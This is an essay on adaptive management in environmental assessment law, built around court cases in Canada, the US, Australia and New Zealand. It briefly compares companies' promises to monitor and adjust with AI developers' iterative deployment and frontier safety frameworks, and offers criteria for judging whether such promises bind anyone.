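# Promises to monitor and adjust: adaptive management as cover for risky projects, and the same worry about iterative AI deployment

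## What adaptive management and iterative deployment mean

Adaptive management is a way of running a project, a fishery or a forest when nobody knows for certain how nature will respond. Managers act, measure the results against objectives they set beforehand, and adjust their approach based on what they learn. Companies also propose it to regulators when they seek approval for projects whose effects they cannot predict. In 2013, for example, a Canadian review panel concluded that Shell's planned expansion of its Jackpine mine in Alberta's oil sands was likely to cause "significant adverse environmental effects", the first such finding for an oil sands mine under Canada's 2012 assessment law. Shell had proposed adaptive management for some of the problems, and the proposal played a part in how the panel judged them, according to Olszynski (2017), in *Assessing Adaptive Management in Alberta's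 Energy Resource Sector*. The Canadian government approved the expansion that December.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar promise when they say they release their systems step by step and learn from how people use them. The environmental version is decades older and has a much longer written record.

### How a project gets its permit

In most countries an agency may not permit a large mine or dam until somebody has studied its likely effects in an environmental impact assessment. In Alberta the company first writes an impact statement, which covers what the project would do to water, air and wildlife and how the company proposes to avoid, reduce or repair the harm, which is called mitigation. A panel or agency then reviews the statement and writes an assessment report. If the project is approved, the regulator issues a permit with conditions, such as a noise limit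 or a duty to monitor, and the company sends in follow-up reports for as long as the permit requires them. Olszynski collected all four kinds of document for thirteen energy projects to find out what became of the adaptive management their owners had proposed.

The procedure relies heavily on prediction. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the effects of their actions, including the permits they grant, before they decide. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, describe a legal process in which people first argue over drafts and alternatives, and the agency then makes a final decision, which it must defend in court if someone sues. Under the Endangered Species Act, for instance, the US Fish and Wildlife Service must decide once whether an action taken today will jeopardize a species in the future. It may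 reconsider only if the federal government still has control over the action and either new information or a change in the action raises effects the Service had not considered.

Ruhl and Fischman compare making a single decision up front to flipping a switch, whereas adaptive management is more like turning a dial as information gradually comes in. A company that promises to adjust is asking the regulator for approval now based on changes it would make later, when the public debate will be over.

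### Where the idea came from

Fisheries scientists had the basic idea of adaptive management by 1957. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, quote two of them, Beverton and Holt, who pointed out that the changes a regulation causes in a fishery provide exactly the information researchers had been missing. A generation later, the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre outside Vienna, developed the framework and named it. In *Adaptive Management a Personal History*, Holling and Sundstrom (2015), Holling recalls that he was looking for a book title when he read that survivors of an earthquake in Managua had got little help from the city's formal facilities and had relied on their extended families instead. That was when he thought of the word "adaptive".

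Holling's group objected to treating the impact statement as a one-off forecast. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a short version of the work for officials and executives, dismissed the statement as "a long catalog of possible impacts", static and often abused. The group argued that nobody can foresee most of the results of an environmental programme, so assessment should continue after the decision is made. They proposed instead a series of workshops in which scientists, managers and people with opposed interests would build a computer model together, use it to compare options, and do the research that the model showed to be missing. They would keep monitoring and revising after an option had gone into effect, with the cost of monitoring and repair in the budget from the start. Holling (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, kept the concept of impact assessment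 but asked for a better understanding of how ecosystems work.

Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who had worked with Holling since the late 1960s, took the idea further in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). He argued that people learn how much harvesting a wild population can stand mainly by harvesting it. They could not learn this from basic research, for two reasons. The most important processes, such as the spread of insect pests or the way wolves respond when moose become scarce, show up only over large areas or many years, where experiments are expensive and slow to reward the scientist. A population that managers hold at one level also gives little evidence about how it would behave at another. Walters therefore wanted managers to treat their own decisions as experiments.

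### The six-step cycle

Practitioners usually draw adaptive management as a loop of six steps. *Adaptive Management*, a technical guide for the US Department of the Interior (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro, 2009), uses this loop, and so does Olszynski. Duck hunting is a simple example because the American authorities set its rules every year.

1. Define the problem. The agency wants hunters to be able to take as many ducks as possible over the long run while the population stays in line with the goals of a North American waterfowl plan. It does not know how strongly hunting affects the following year's numbers.
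2. Design the plan. The agency lists the rules it could adopt, say a restrictive season or a moderate one. It writes down rival models of the duck population that predict different numbers after the same season, and it decides what to count.
3. Implement it. The agency sets the rules and the season opens.
4. Monitor. Biologists count the ducks in time for the next decision.
5. Evaluate. They compare the count with each model's prediction and put more trust in the models that came close.
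6. Revise. The agency sets the next season's rules with the updated models, and the loop begins again.

Most of the thinking happens in the first two steps. Managers need an objective to tell whether a result is bad and a prediction to tell whether it is surprising. Williams and colleagues complain that many managers believe they are practising adaptive management when they only monitor and occasionally change something. They note that a great many natural systems are monitored in some way, but in most cases nobody uses the data systematically to improve decisions.

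Ducks also suit adaptive management unusually well, because the count arrives within a year and the agency can tighten the rules next time. In forestry, the effects of a decision may take decades to measure. The decision to build a dam is made only once, and afterwards the operator can adjust mainly how much water to release and when. Williams and colleagues list nine questions for managers to ask before choosing the method. One is whether they will be able to change their actions in response to what they learn. If they won't, Williams and colleagues advise a different approach.

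### Active and passive adaptive management

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways of learning from management. In trial and error, the early choices are haphazard and the manager keeps whatever seems to work. A passive adaptive manager uses past data to build a single best model, acts as though it were correct, and updates it as new data come in. An active adaptive manager considers several rival models and chooses actions partly to learn which model is right.

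The sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia show why the difference matters. In records from 1939 to 1973, the more adults the managers allowed to spawn, the more fish came back four years later, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. The line must bend somewhere, because a river can support only so many young fish, but the managers had never let enough salmon through to find out where. Walters drew two curves that fitted the records equally well but diverged at higher numbers of spawners. One implied that the fishery would catch more in the long run if it let more fish spawn. A manager who assumes the present number of spawners is best will keep it there, so the new data will continue to fit both curves.

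Walters and Holling suggest getting past the stalemate by laying out the choice in a table. The numbers below come from their simplified case and give each policy's long-term value relative to leaving things alone.

| Policy | If the current stock is already the best | If a larger stock would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current stock | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let the stock grow, as an experiment | 0.5 | 2.0 |

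Suppose the manager assigns probability *p* to the current stock already being the best. The experiment then has an expected value of 0.5*p* + 2.0(1 − *p*), which is more than 1.0 whenever *p* is below two thirds. So a manager who thinks the status quo is probably right can still have good reason to test it. But the loss comes before the gain, so for a manager who counts only the next few catches, the 2.0 shrinks until the experiment is not worth running.

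Passive management costs less in the short run, and sometimes it works well. But managers may monitor diligently and still not learn why a policy failed. In the Florida Everglades, where dikes and canals had changed the flow of water, the number of wading birds had fallen drastically. In 1985 the authorities adopted a plan to release water into the national park in a pattern closer to the natural seasonal one, on the single hypothesis that the animals needed that pattern. Walters and Holling suggested two other possibilities: at least one species, the white ibis, might have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas, or the birds might have depended on marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area that the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would fail to recover and the monitoring would not show why.

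Small, cautious changes are also a poor compromise. Walters found that their effects tend to get lost in background noise while the changes still annoy the people who bear the burden, so a manager does better to make a large, informative change or none. Large changes are easier to justify when there are many similar units, because the manager of ten lakes can try a new policy on two and keep the other eight for comparison. When a system is unique, the risk of an experiment often outweighs what the manager could learn from it. Most mines and dams are closer to this case than to the ten lakes, so the adaptive management their operators can reasonably offer will usually be passive and have the same problem as the Everglades.

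### Iterative deployment and frontier safety frameworks

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. The developer tests a model, releases it, perhaps to a small group first, and watches how people use and misuse it. The developer can then retrain the model, change the filters around it or tighten the rules for users. It can also withdraw a model or an update and restore an earlier version, called a rollback. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-known advocate of the practice and argues that society needs time to adjust to each step.

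A frontier safety framework is a policy that a developer publishes for its most capable ("frontier") models. In it, the developer lists the risks it tests for, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The developer also states what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability, such as strengthen safeguards, tighten security around the model itself or delay its release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have one, under different names.

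### Working procedure or permission to go ahead

"We will monitor and adjust" can describe a working procedure or only secure permission to go ahead, and nearly everybody uses the phrase, so its presence doesn't show which. Olszynski reports that roughly 90% of the projects then on Canada's federal assessment registry mentioned adaptive management at least once in connection with mitigation. Researchers have also used the term loosely. In *Adaptive management where are we now*, Rist, Campbell and Frost (2013) found that more than half of the studies that reported putting it into practice claimed success, and that none of them measured the benefits or costs against an alternative. Williams and Brown, who advocate the method, concede that its record of documented success is "rather modest". Ruhl and Fischman use "a/m-lite" (AM-lite from here on) for the version they found in American agencies,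 which lacks the steps needed to learn and respond.

Even managers who sincerely intend to correct a project may be unable to, because the project changes the situation in which they would have to act. IIASA gave the example of the Santee River, which engineers diverted into Charleston Harbor on the US east coast. The diversion was supposed to help flush out silt and pollutants, but it created a stagnant layer of salt water that trapped them and raised the cost of dredging. By then the scheme was also generating electricity, and returning the river to its old course had become politically impractical.

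Anyone who has to judge a promise of this kind, whether it comes from a mining company or an AI developer, can check five things:

- What the promise does in the decision. It may be an extra precaution on top of good evidence that the harm will be small, or it may be standing in for that evidence.
- What the plan requires. A plan with some grip sets a threshold, meaning a measured level at which something must change, and names the action that must follow. Both are among the five elements recommended in the Environmental Law Institute's *Irreconcilable Differences or Comfortably Compatible?* (2022).
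- What happened afterwards. Follow-up reports, or the history of a model after its release, may reveal whether anybody changed anything when the results were bad.
- Who gains by not correcting. At Charleston it was whoever wanted the electricity.
- Who can enforce it. A promise is binding only if someone other than its maker can enforce it and the maker cannot drop it at will.

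## How a promise to adjust later gets a project approved now

Some environmental laws allow a project to go ahead only if an agency first finds that serious harm is unlikely. Under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act of 1992, since replaced, the usual finding was that the project, with its mitigation, was not likely to cause significant harm. The US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that the actions they authorize are not likely to jeopardize a protected species.

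An agency that lacks the evidence for such a finding can refuse the permit or wait until it knows more. If the company promises to monitor and adjust, the agency has a third option. It can count the company's future corrections as mitigation, conclude that the harm will therefore probably stay within the legal limit, make the finding and issue the permit, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river or the species.

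### The Kearl oil sands mine

Imperial Oil planned to dig four open pits north of Fort McMurray, Alberta, and to mine there until 2060. It needed an authorization from Canada's fisheries department, which thought the possible harm serious enough to refer the mine to a joint federal and provincial review panel. In February 2007, the panel found that the mine was not likely to cause significant adverse effects, provided that Imperial and the authorities carried out the proposed mitigation and the panel's recommendations. Without that finding, the government could have approved the mine only by concluding that significant harm was "justified in the circumstances".

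Four environmental groups challenged the panel's report in the Federal Court of Canada in *Pembina Institute for Appropriate Development v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), better known as the Kearl case. They argued that the panel had relied on measures that might not work. The Act required mitigation to be "technically and economically feasible", and Justice Danièle Tremblay-Lamer agreed that the mere possibility of future research did not qualify. But she upheld most of the report.

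The dispute was sharpest over end pit lakes. Imperial proposed to put tailings, the wet waste from extracting bitumen, into a mined-out pit and cover them with fresh water, expecting a healthy lake to form. Such a lake starts to operate only when the mine closes, then decades away. The panel had predictions from computer models and asked for a physical test well before closure. The groups objected that nobody could call the lakes feasible if they still needed testing. The judge replied that the panel's approach was broadly consistent with adaptive management and that the uncertainty was not so great "that it should paralyze the entire project".

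She took a similar view of the peatlands that the mine would destroy. Nobody was sure how to restore them, but people had considerable experience rebuilding marshes, and Imperial planned about 900 hectares of marsh. Since the Act counted replacement as mitigation, she held that adaptive management could deal with the remaining uncertainty. The experience with marshes did not show whether anyone could restore a peatland.

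The panel knew even less about the yellow rail, a protected bird. Environment Canada had warned that the bird's habitat could not be reclaimed with current technology. Nobody knew how many yellow rails lived in the area or could estimate the effect on them. The panel recommended a regional study within two years. The judge accepted that a study is not mitigation, but held that the panel had not meant it as mitigation and had handled the uncertainty reasonably, so the finding of no significant harm stood.

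Her general rule is that adaptive management allows a project with uncertain and potentially harmful effects to proceed if its managers can adjust to new information and there is already "sufficient information" about the effects and possible mitigation. Whether a project can proceed therefore depends largely on how much information counts as sufficient.

The groups won on greenhouse gases. Imperial expected the mine to emit 3.7 million tonnes a year, as much as 800,000 cars. The panel had relied on targets for emissions per barrel, which would not stop the total from rising as production grew, and it had not explained why it considered the emissions insignificant. The judge sent that one question back for an explanation. Imperial lost its fisheries authorization as a result, but the department re-issued it on 6 June 2008, three months after the ruling and reportedly on identical terms, according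 to ABLawg's *Back on track to socio-ecological ruin* (2008), a post on the University of Calgary law faculty's blog. Mondaq's *Court sends Kearl decision back for clarification of rationale*, a legal commentary, described uncertainty to industry readers as a normal part of assessment and "a factor to be managed".

### Kwasniak's critique

Kwasniak (2010) argues in *Use and Abuse of Adaptive Management in Environmental Assessment Law and Practice* that the court used adaptive management in a way Parliament had not provided for. The Act mentioned it only once, in a provision on follow-up, which is the monitoring that checks an assessment's predictions after the project has gone ahead. It defined mitigation as the "elimination, reduction or control" of harm and did not mention measures that might achieve this later. Officials also had to ensure that somebody carried out the mitigation, which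 is hard to do when the measures are not yet known. If a basic assessment left it uncertain whether the harm would be significant, the Act required officials to refer the project to mediation or a panel review. Kwasniak infers that Parliament wanted officials to respond to uncertainty by investigating further.

Kwasniak also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a regulator has good evidence that chemical X will not harm a lake and allows a factory to discharge it. Years later somebody invents chemical Y, which reacts with X and damages the lake. No assessment could have foreseen this, so it makes sense for the regulator to keep the power to change the permit. The uncertainty about the end pit lakes was different because nobody knew whether the basic technique would work. She calls Imperial's approach trial and error, which in her view is not adaptive management.

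Her reading of the Act is persuasive, but she is less clear about how much certainty it required. In places she writes that a measure must be "known to work", but elsewhere she asks only for enough evidence to reasonably conclude that it will, even if nobody has tried it before. The second standard is more workable and close to the judge's "sufficient information". She and the judge disagree about whether computer models were sufficient for the lakes. Imperial named a possible fallback, water treatment, and had decades for research. But if the lakes fail when the mine closes, the regulator can no longer refuse the mine, so the court should have applied a stricter standard of proof to the promise to fix problems later.

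### Why the promise may bind nobody

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, an agency can approve a project without finding that the harm will be small. It must write a full impact statement if it expects significant effects, but a shorter assessment is enough if it finds none. A promise to adjust may let the agency avoid writing the full statement, or make the harm look milder in the statement if it does write one.

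In 1984 the Forest Service approved in principle a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The valley below was a critical winter range for the state's largest migratory deer herd. State officials feared that the herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of 15%. The county and the state would have to take most of the measures that might protect the deer, such as zoning to limit building on their winter range. The Forest Service described its own proposals as conceptual. An appeals court held that the Service could not rely on mitigation that nobody had developed.

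The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for people to judge how serious the harm will be, but need not adopt a plan or obtain any assurance that others will do their part. The Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It would have let the Forest Service approve the resort even if that meant losing the entire herd, as long as the Service had properly assessed the consequences.

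A second case concerned a promise that an agency had adopted. The Bureau of Land Management had left Factory Butte, in Utah, open to off-road vehicles, and its plan stated that the area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". Environmental groups sued in 1999 and argued, among other things, that this obliged the Bureau to run an intensive monitoring programme. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A court can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action, and a land-use plan is normally a statement of priorities that depends on funding and on what else is urgent. The Court allowed for exceptions when a plan repeats an existing legal duty, or perhaps when its wording clearly creates a binding commitment. Justice Scalia also warned that if judges enforced such plans, agencies would write vaguer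 ones.

The groups also wanted a new assessment because vehicle use had increased. The Court held that the Bureau had completed its action when it approved the plan, so the Act did not require another assessment unless the Bureau amended or revised the plan.

Under these two rulings, a federal agency can cite future adjustment when it approves a project, but it does not have to adopt a plan for it. If it does adopt one, outsiders often cannot enforce it. Some promises can still be binding, though. *Norton* concerned an agency's promise about its own work, and an agency can make a company's promise a condition of its permit, as the Forest Service did with erosion control at Sandy Butte.

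### What changed in 2025

In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, most of which dated in some form to 1978. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the Council made it final in January 2026. The *Robertson* Court had based the duty to discuss mitigation partly on the statute and, "more expressly", on those regulations. The regulations also required agencies to update an impact statement when significant new information appeared, so monitoring might have forced a second review. As of late 2026, both duties rest on the wording of the statute, earlier rulings and each agency's own procedures.

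The Supreme Court also made these assessments harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), it reinstated the approval of a railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. It told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of an assessment. It added that judges need not overturn an approval because of a flawed assessment unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project if the assessment had included more.

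The case will probably make it harder to challenge an impact statement for describing future adjustments in too little detail, although it was not about adaptive management. It left *Robertson* and *Norton* in place and did not loosen the Endangered Species Act's rule on jeopardy.

### The critics' argument and its weak points

The critics' case against counting a promise as mitigation comes down to five premises:

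1. The law allows the project only if the agency first finds that the harm will stay within a certain limit.
2. The evidence available at the time does not support that finding.
3. A promise to monitor and adjust adds no evidence about how much harm the project will do or whether anyone can repair it.
4. The agency makes the finding anyway, because it treats the promised adjustment as a remedy that is known to work.
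5. After the permit has been issued, outsiders often cannot make anyone keep the promise.

If all five hold, the project has gone ahead without the evidence the law required, and people have little recourse if it goes wrong.

The first premise holds for the Canadian Act of 1992 and the Endangered Species Act, but not for the National Environmental Policy Act, which lets an agency knowingly approve a harmful project. Where the law sets a limit, American courts have tended to side with the critics. Ruhl and Fischman conclude from the cases that adaptive management, however well designed, cannot replace showing that a plan will meet the legal standard. The fifth premise is weaker in Canada than in the United States. After a panel review, the Canadian government had to design a follow-up programme and make sure it was carried out, although Kwasniak notes that regulators could demand changes only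 if the law or the permit gave them the power.

The third premise is too strong. A promise does reduce the expected harm if somebody is likely to notice the problem, act on it and succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has an 80% chance of detecting the harm in time, the operator then has an 80% chance of acting, and the remedy then has an 80% chance of working. The chance that the harm is corrected is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Such a promise is worth having, but an agency that counts it as full mitigation ignores the 49% chance that the harm goes uncorrected. For the end pit lakes, the least certain step was whether the remedy would work. Olszynski's survey of Alberta energy projects bears mainly on whether operators act.

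### The case for approving under uncertainty

Defenders of the practice answer that no project could meet a demand for certainty. In the Kearl case the Federal Court of Canada quoted an earlier ruling that "finality and certainty in environmental assessment can never be achieved". The judge reasoned that if a panel had to remove all doubt, it could not assess a project early in its planning. She also rejected the idea that companies should propose only technologies that others have already used, since this would stifle innovations that might benefit the environment.

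American judges have been sympathetic too. In the D.C. Circuit's *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), conservation groups challenged the Bureau of Land Management's approval of a natural gas field in Wyoming. The trial court had held that the Bureau's reliance on adaptive management for mitigation was not arbitrary (Environmental Law Reporter summary, 2009). The appeals court agreed, and called adaptable mitigation a responsible choice when a project's effects are uncertain. A review of the case law published by the Environmental Defense Fund (2018) found that courts had ruled for agencies on adaptive management more often than against them, although they were less willing to uphold plans that lacked detail.

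Defenders of adaptive management are right that a permit that can change is better than one that can't, and Kwasniak also wants permits to be flexible. That is a reason to write adjustment into the permit, but it doesn't justify counting the adjustment towards the agency's finding before anyone knows whether it will work.

The claim that a stricter rule would block every project is also exaggerated. Canada's government could have accepted that the Kearl mine might do significant harm and still defended it as worthwhile. Kwasniak concedes that an adaptive management plan could have been part of that defence. An American agency, too, can decide under the National Environmental Policy Act that a project's benefits outweigh its damage. Projects can still go ahead this way, though officials may dislike having to admit what the public stands to lose.

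### Would the project have been approved without the promise?

The simplest way to judge whether an approval depended on a promise is to ask whether the agency would have approved the project without it. A reader can test this by crossing out every measure in the assessment that nobody has yet designed or shown to work, then checking whether the conclusion still follows. Phrases such as "provided that the mitigation measures are implemented" are a good place to start.

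The Sandy Butte resort could probably have been approved without a promise to adjust later, since the law allowed the Forest Service to approve it whatever happened to the deer. This is more doubtful for Kearl. At least three of the ten water-protection measures the judge listed depended on pit lakes, and it is hard to see how the panel could have reached the same finding on water quality if it had left them out.

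When the answer is no, the promised correction needs the same evidence as any other mitigation. The company should be able to show that the remedy has worked somewhere comparable, or at least in a realistic test, and that there will still be time to use it after monitoring reveals the damage.

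## Checking the plan for objectives, thresholds and required actions

If an approval depends on a promise to adjust, the adaptive management plan is the next document to read. A plan can describe monitoring at length without committing anyone to change anything. American judges have read many of these plans closely, because a project's opponents can ask a court to overturn an approval that relies on a weak one.

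### How AM-lite differs from passive adaptive management

Six years after their first article on the courts, the legal scholars Fischman and Ruhl (2016) defined AM-lite more exactly in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*. They describe it as a form of passive adaptive management that fails to provide for the repeated steps a manager needs to learn. Agencies take three shortcuts: they do not set clear objectives and procedures, they do not set thresholds for the monitoring data, or they do not say what they will do when the data cross a threshold.

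In the duck season example, a passive manager sets the season using her best model and changes next year's rules if the count differs from the model's prediction. Under AM-lite, she would set the same season and promise to count the ducks and consider appropriate changes, but no count could prove her wrong because she never wrote down a target or a prediction.

A mine's plan is AM-lite if a bad result would not lead to a change. A lack of experiments alone does not make it AM-lite.

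### How often agencies lose in court

Fischman and Ruhl identified the three shortcuts by analysing the federal court opinions published up to the start of 2015. They found that judges had come to understand adaptive management well and often explained what a better plan would need. American law gives agencies a good deal of discretion, which limits what courts can do, but courts have still overturned some AM-lite plans.

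However, most plans never reach a judge, and those that do are a biased sample because people sue over projects they care about and plans they think they can beat.

How strong a plan has to be depends on the law. *Adaptive Management and NEPA in the Courts*, a review by Hart, Glicksman and Peyronnin published by the Environmental Defense Fund, summarizes 24 cases, nearly all under the National Environmental Policy Act. Agencies lost on adaptive management in only three. So few losses are unsurprising after *Robertson*, because an agency that only has to discuss mitigation can satisfy a court with a weaker plan than an agency that has to ensure a species survives.

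### Grazing in the Sawtooth National Forest

In 2004 the Forest Service decided how many sheep could graze on four areas in and around Idaho's Sawtooth National Forest. It had found that the existing grazing did not comply with its own forest plan, and it proposed to correct this through adaptive management, which it defined as clear objectives, monitoring and the flexibility to change course. But it had not written the monitoring plan, and it told members of the public who commented that one "will be developed" if the proposal went ahead.

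An environmental group sued, and in *Western Watersheds Project v. United States Forest Service* (2006), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that the Forest Service had broken the law by, among other failings, not explaining how it would monitor. The Service then added numerical thresholds. On one of the four areas, the grass beside streams had to be more than 4 inches high when the grazing season ended, and the sheep had to disturb less than 20% of the streambank. On higher ground, sagebrush had to cover less than 30% of the land.

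Under the new version, the Service could also shorten the season, cut the number of animals or close an area if the land missed these goals, depending on how far short it fell. A minor adjustment might be enough if the grass stood at 3.5 inches, but at 2 inches the Service would have to make "significant adjustments". Winmill (2011) upheld the revised plan in *Western Watersheds Project v. United States Forest Service*.

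The plan was much better than the first one, though it still left a good deal to the Service's discretion. For instance, it did not define a significant adjustment. The environmental group complained that the plan did not measure sediment in the streams, one of the main harms it feared. The Service answered that sediment has many sources, so measuring it would not show how much the sheep had contributed, whereas trampled banks and missing vegetation would. Winmill deferred to that judgment. The Service's answer is sensible, but it means a stream could get muddier while every measurement in the plan stayed within its limit.

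A plan can also have the reverse problem, with plenty of monitoring but nothing to compare the data with. According to Hart and colleagues, the US Army Corps of Engineers wrote monitoring protocols for its project to deepen the channels of New York Harbor, but no standards for judging the results. It promised to reconsider its dredging practices if necessary but named no alternatives. A federal court rejected the plan in 2006.

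### Smelt and salmon in the same water system

The delta smelt is a small fish found only in the delta of California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers. Two very large water projects, one federal and one state, pump water out of the delta. The pumps draw in smelt, which die even if screens catch them first. In 2005 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the projects would not jeopardize the species, although the plan was to pump more and the latest autumn survey had recorded the fewest smelt ever. The Service admitted that the pumping would harm the fish, but relied on several measures to prevent this, above all a new adaptive management scheme.

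The scheme had six triggers, including the previous autumn's count, the presence of females ready to spawn and the distance between the smelt and the pumps. If conditions set one off, a working group of officials would consider the matter and could send a second committee a recommendation to reduce pumping or change river flows, which the committee was free to reject.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), the federal judge Oliver Wanger called the scheme "an organizational flow chart". Officials had to hold meetings and make recommendations, but "nothing requires that any actions ever be taken". He held that the scheme did not give the reasonable certainty that the Endangered Species Act requires.

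California's water department had defended the scheme's lack of fixed responses. It argued that fixing them would severely weaken the scheme, because nobody could estimate the total number of smelt or explain why it varied so widely from year to year. The department had a point about some of the triggers. The one for young smelt was set at zero in May and June, so a single fish at the pumps would set it off, and the department said it was meant only to alert officials. Wanger replied that the agencies could commit to some enforceable measures without fixing every response in advance.

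The department also offered evidence that officials had acted on the triggers twice in 2005. Wanger excluded it because it came after the Service's decision. His ruling therefore establishes only that the plan allowed the committees to neglect the smelt, not that they did.

The Service's 2008 replacement plan set numerical limits. The pumps can make two of the delta's river channels flow backwards, carrying smelt towards the pumps. One measure described in the *Consolidated Delta Smelt Cases* limited this backward flow to an average of 2,000 cubic feet per second over 14 days once monitoring showed that migrating adults were at risk.

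A plan of this sort already existed for salmon in the same water system. Salmon eggs begin to die when the water reaches 57°F, and none survive at 62°F. From mid-April to the end of September, the US Bureau of Reclamation therefore had to release enough cold water from Shasta Reservoir to keep a stretch of the Sacramento River at a daily average of 56°F or below. If it could not, it had to consult the fisheries agency again before announcing how much water its customers would get that year. This rule was a condition of the permit that allowed the projects to kill some protected fish, so the Bureau risked losing that permission if it broke the rule. Wanger (2008), in *Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations v. Gutierrez*, upheld these measures and contrasted them with the smelt scheme.

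Even the salmon rule was less strict than it sounds. The Bureau had only to "target" 56°F, and only where forecasts suggested that it could meet the limit. In every year since 1993 except two wet ones, the agencies had moved the point at which the limit applied further upstream, so the same limit protected a shorter stretch of river. Wanger accepted this because most of the salmon nests lay upstream. The fisheries agency lost instead because it had assumed in its models that the climate of 1922 to 1994 would continue for another 25 years, and had not considered how warming would affect the rivers.

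A court can approve a plan that has no required action. In Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the Bureau of Land Management allowed oil and gas development near a herd of elk. Its plan had seven measurable standards, for such things as herd size and calf survival, and a team of officials would choose from six recommended measures if it decided that a change was needed. Like the smelt scheme, the plan left the response to a committee, but a federal court upheld it in 2014 under the National Environmental Policy Act, though it might well have failed under the Endangered Species Act.

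### The Columbia River dams

The Columbia River plan had numerical goals and substantial funding. Federal agencies run hydroelectric dams there that kill large numbers of young salmon. In 2008 the fisheries agency concluded that the dams would not jeopardize the protected species over the next ten years, because the agencies that run the dams would improve the fish's habitat elsewhere. Those agencies committed up to $938 million to measures for salmon under agreements with states and tribes. They also promised specific gains, such as a 23% improvement in habitat quality in Catherine Creek by 2017.

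The agencies had listed projects only up to 2013, and they expected most of the gains to come later. At Catherine Creek, the work from 2007 to 2009 accounted for only 4%. The agencies argued that the later projects were certain to happen because they had committed to the numbers. Redden (2011), in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, rejected this argument. He wrote that an agency may list actions and modify them as circumstances change, but that it is another thing "to simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

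He also had practical reasons for doubt. Habitat work was behind schedule, and the agencies had achieved only about a quarter of the benefit they expected in the river's estuary because some projects proved infeasible or were delayed. He contrasted the plan with one at Lake Mead, on the Colorado River, which required an agency to acquire a fixed area of replacement habitat by a set date. The record in that case showed that enough land was available.

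Redden did not ask for certainty about results, because he thought requiring it would rule out any new approach, including removing dams. He also left the plan in force until the end of 2013, because cancelling it would have removed measures that helped the fish. The agencies had to produce a new plan by January 2014. Simon (2016), in *National Wildlife Federation et al v. National Marine Fisheries Service et al*, later ordered another opinion, due in March 2018.

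The smelt and Columbia rulings are more useful for checking a plan than for predicting what an American court would now decide, because in 2019 the federal wildlife agencies wrote into their regulations that measures included in a proposed action need no additional proof of "binding plans".

### Remedies that nobody has evaluated

An agency can name an action without knowing whether it would help. The Cortez Hills gold mine in Nevada had to pump out groundwater to keep its pit dry, and the Bureau of Land Management expected the pumping to dry up some nearby springs and streams. The Bureau listed possible measures in its impact statement but said their feasibility and success would depend on conditions at each site and on the details of the mitigation plan. In 2009 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found this inadequate because the Bureau had not assessed whether the measures could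 prevent the harm. The court did not accept uncertainty about the groundwater as an excuse. In the Wyoming elk case, by contrast, the Bureau had cited studies showing that elk avoid roads, which gave it some reason to think that closing roads would help.

The Ninth Circuit was blunter two years later, in a case about whether the grizzly bears around Yellowstone still needed legal protection. The plan for the bears lacked specific triggers and responses, and the court wrote that "it is not enough to invoke 'adaptive management' as an answer to scientific uncertainty", a line Hart and colleagues quote.

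### Conditions set by courts in Australia and New Zealand

Courts elsewhere have reached similar conclusions under different laws. In New South Wales, a caving club challenged a limestone quarry that might damage nearby caves and the groundwater in them. In *Newcastle and Hunter Valley Speleological Society v. Upper Hunter Shire Council* (2010), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the state's Land and Environment Court allowed the quarry, subject to conditions that included adaptive management. He observed that people invoke the concept more often than they carry it out, and he distinguished it from a "suck it and see" trial-and-error approach.

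Preston defines adaptive management as explicitly testing whether a project is meeting defined goals. The operator may change its methods within set limits, but the goal stays fixed. The monitoring must also be good enough to give statistical confidence in the result, a requirement few of the American plans address. If counts of a rare fish vary widely by chance, a real decline may go unnoticed for years, even if the plan sets a precise threshold.

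New Zealand's Supreme Court went further in *Sustain Our Sounds v. New Zealand King Salmon* (2014). The company wanted to build salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sheltered inlets, where waste from the fish could pollute the water. A board of inquiry had approved some of the farms, but it limited how much feed the company could use at first and made later increases depend on monitoring results.

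The court asked first whether there was enough evidence to be reasonably sure that adaptive management would reduce the uncertainty and control the remaining risk. Only then does a decision-maker weigh how serious the harm might be, how important the project is, how much remains uncertain and how far adaptive management would help. On the last point, the court endorsed four conditions:

- There will be good baseline information about the environment the project will affect.
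- The permit provides for effective monitoring, using appropriate indicators.
- Thresholds trigger a remedy before the damage becomes too great.
- The operator can remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

The court found that the board had met this standard and dismissed the challenge.

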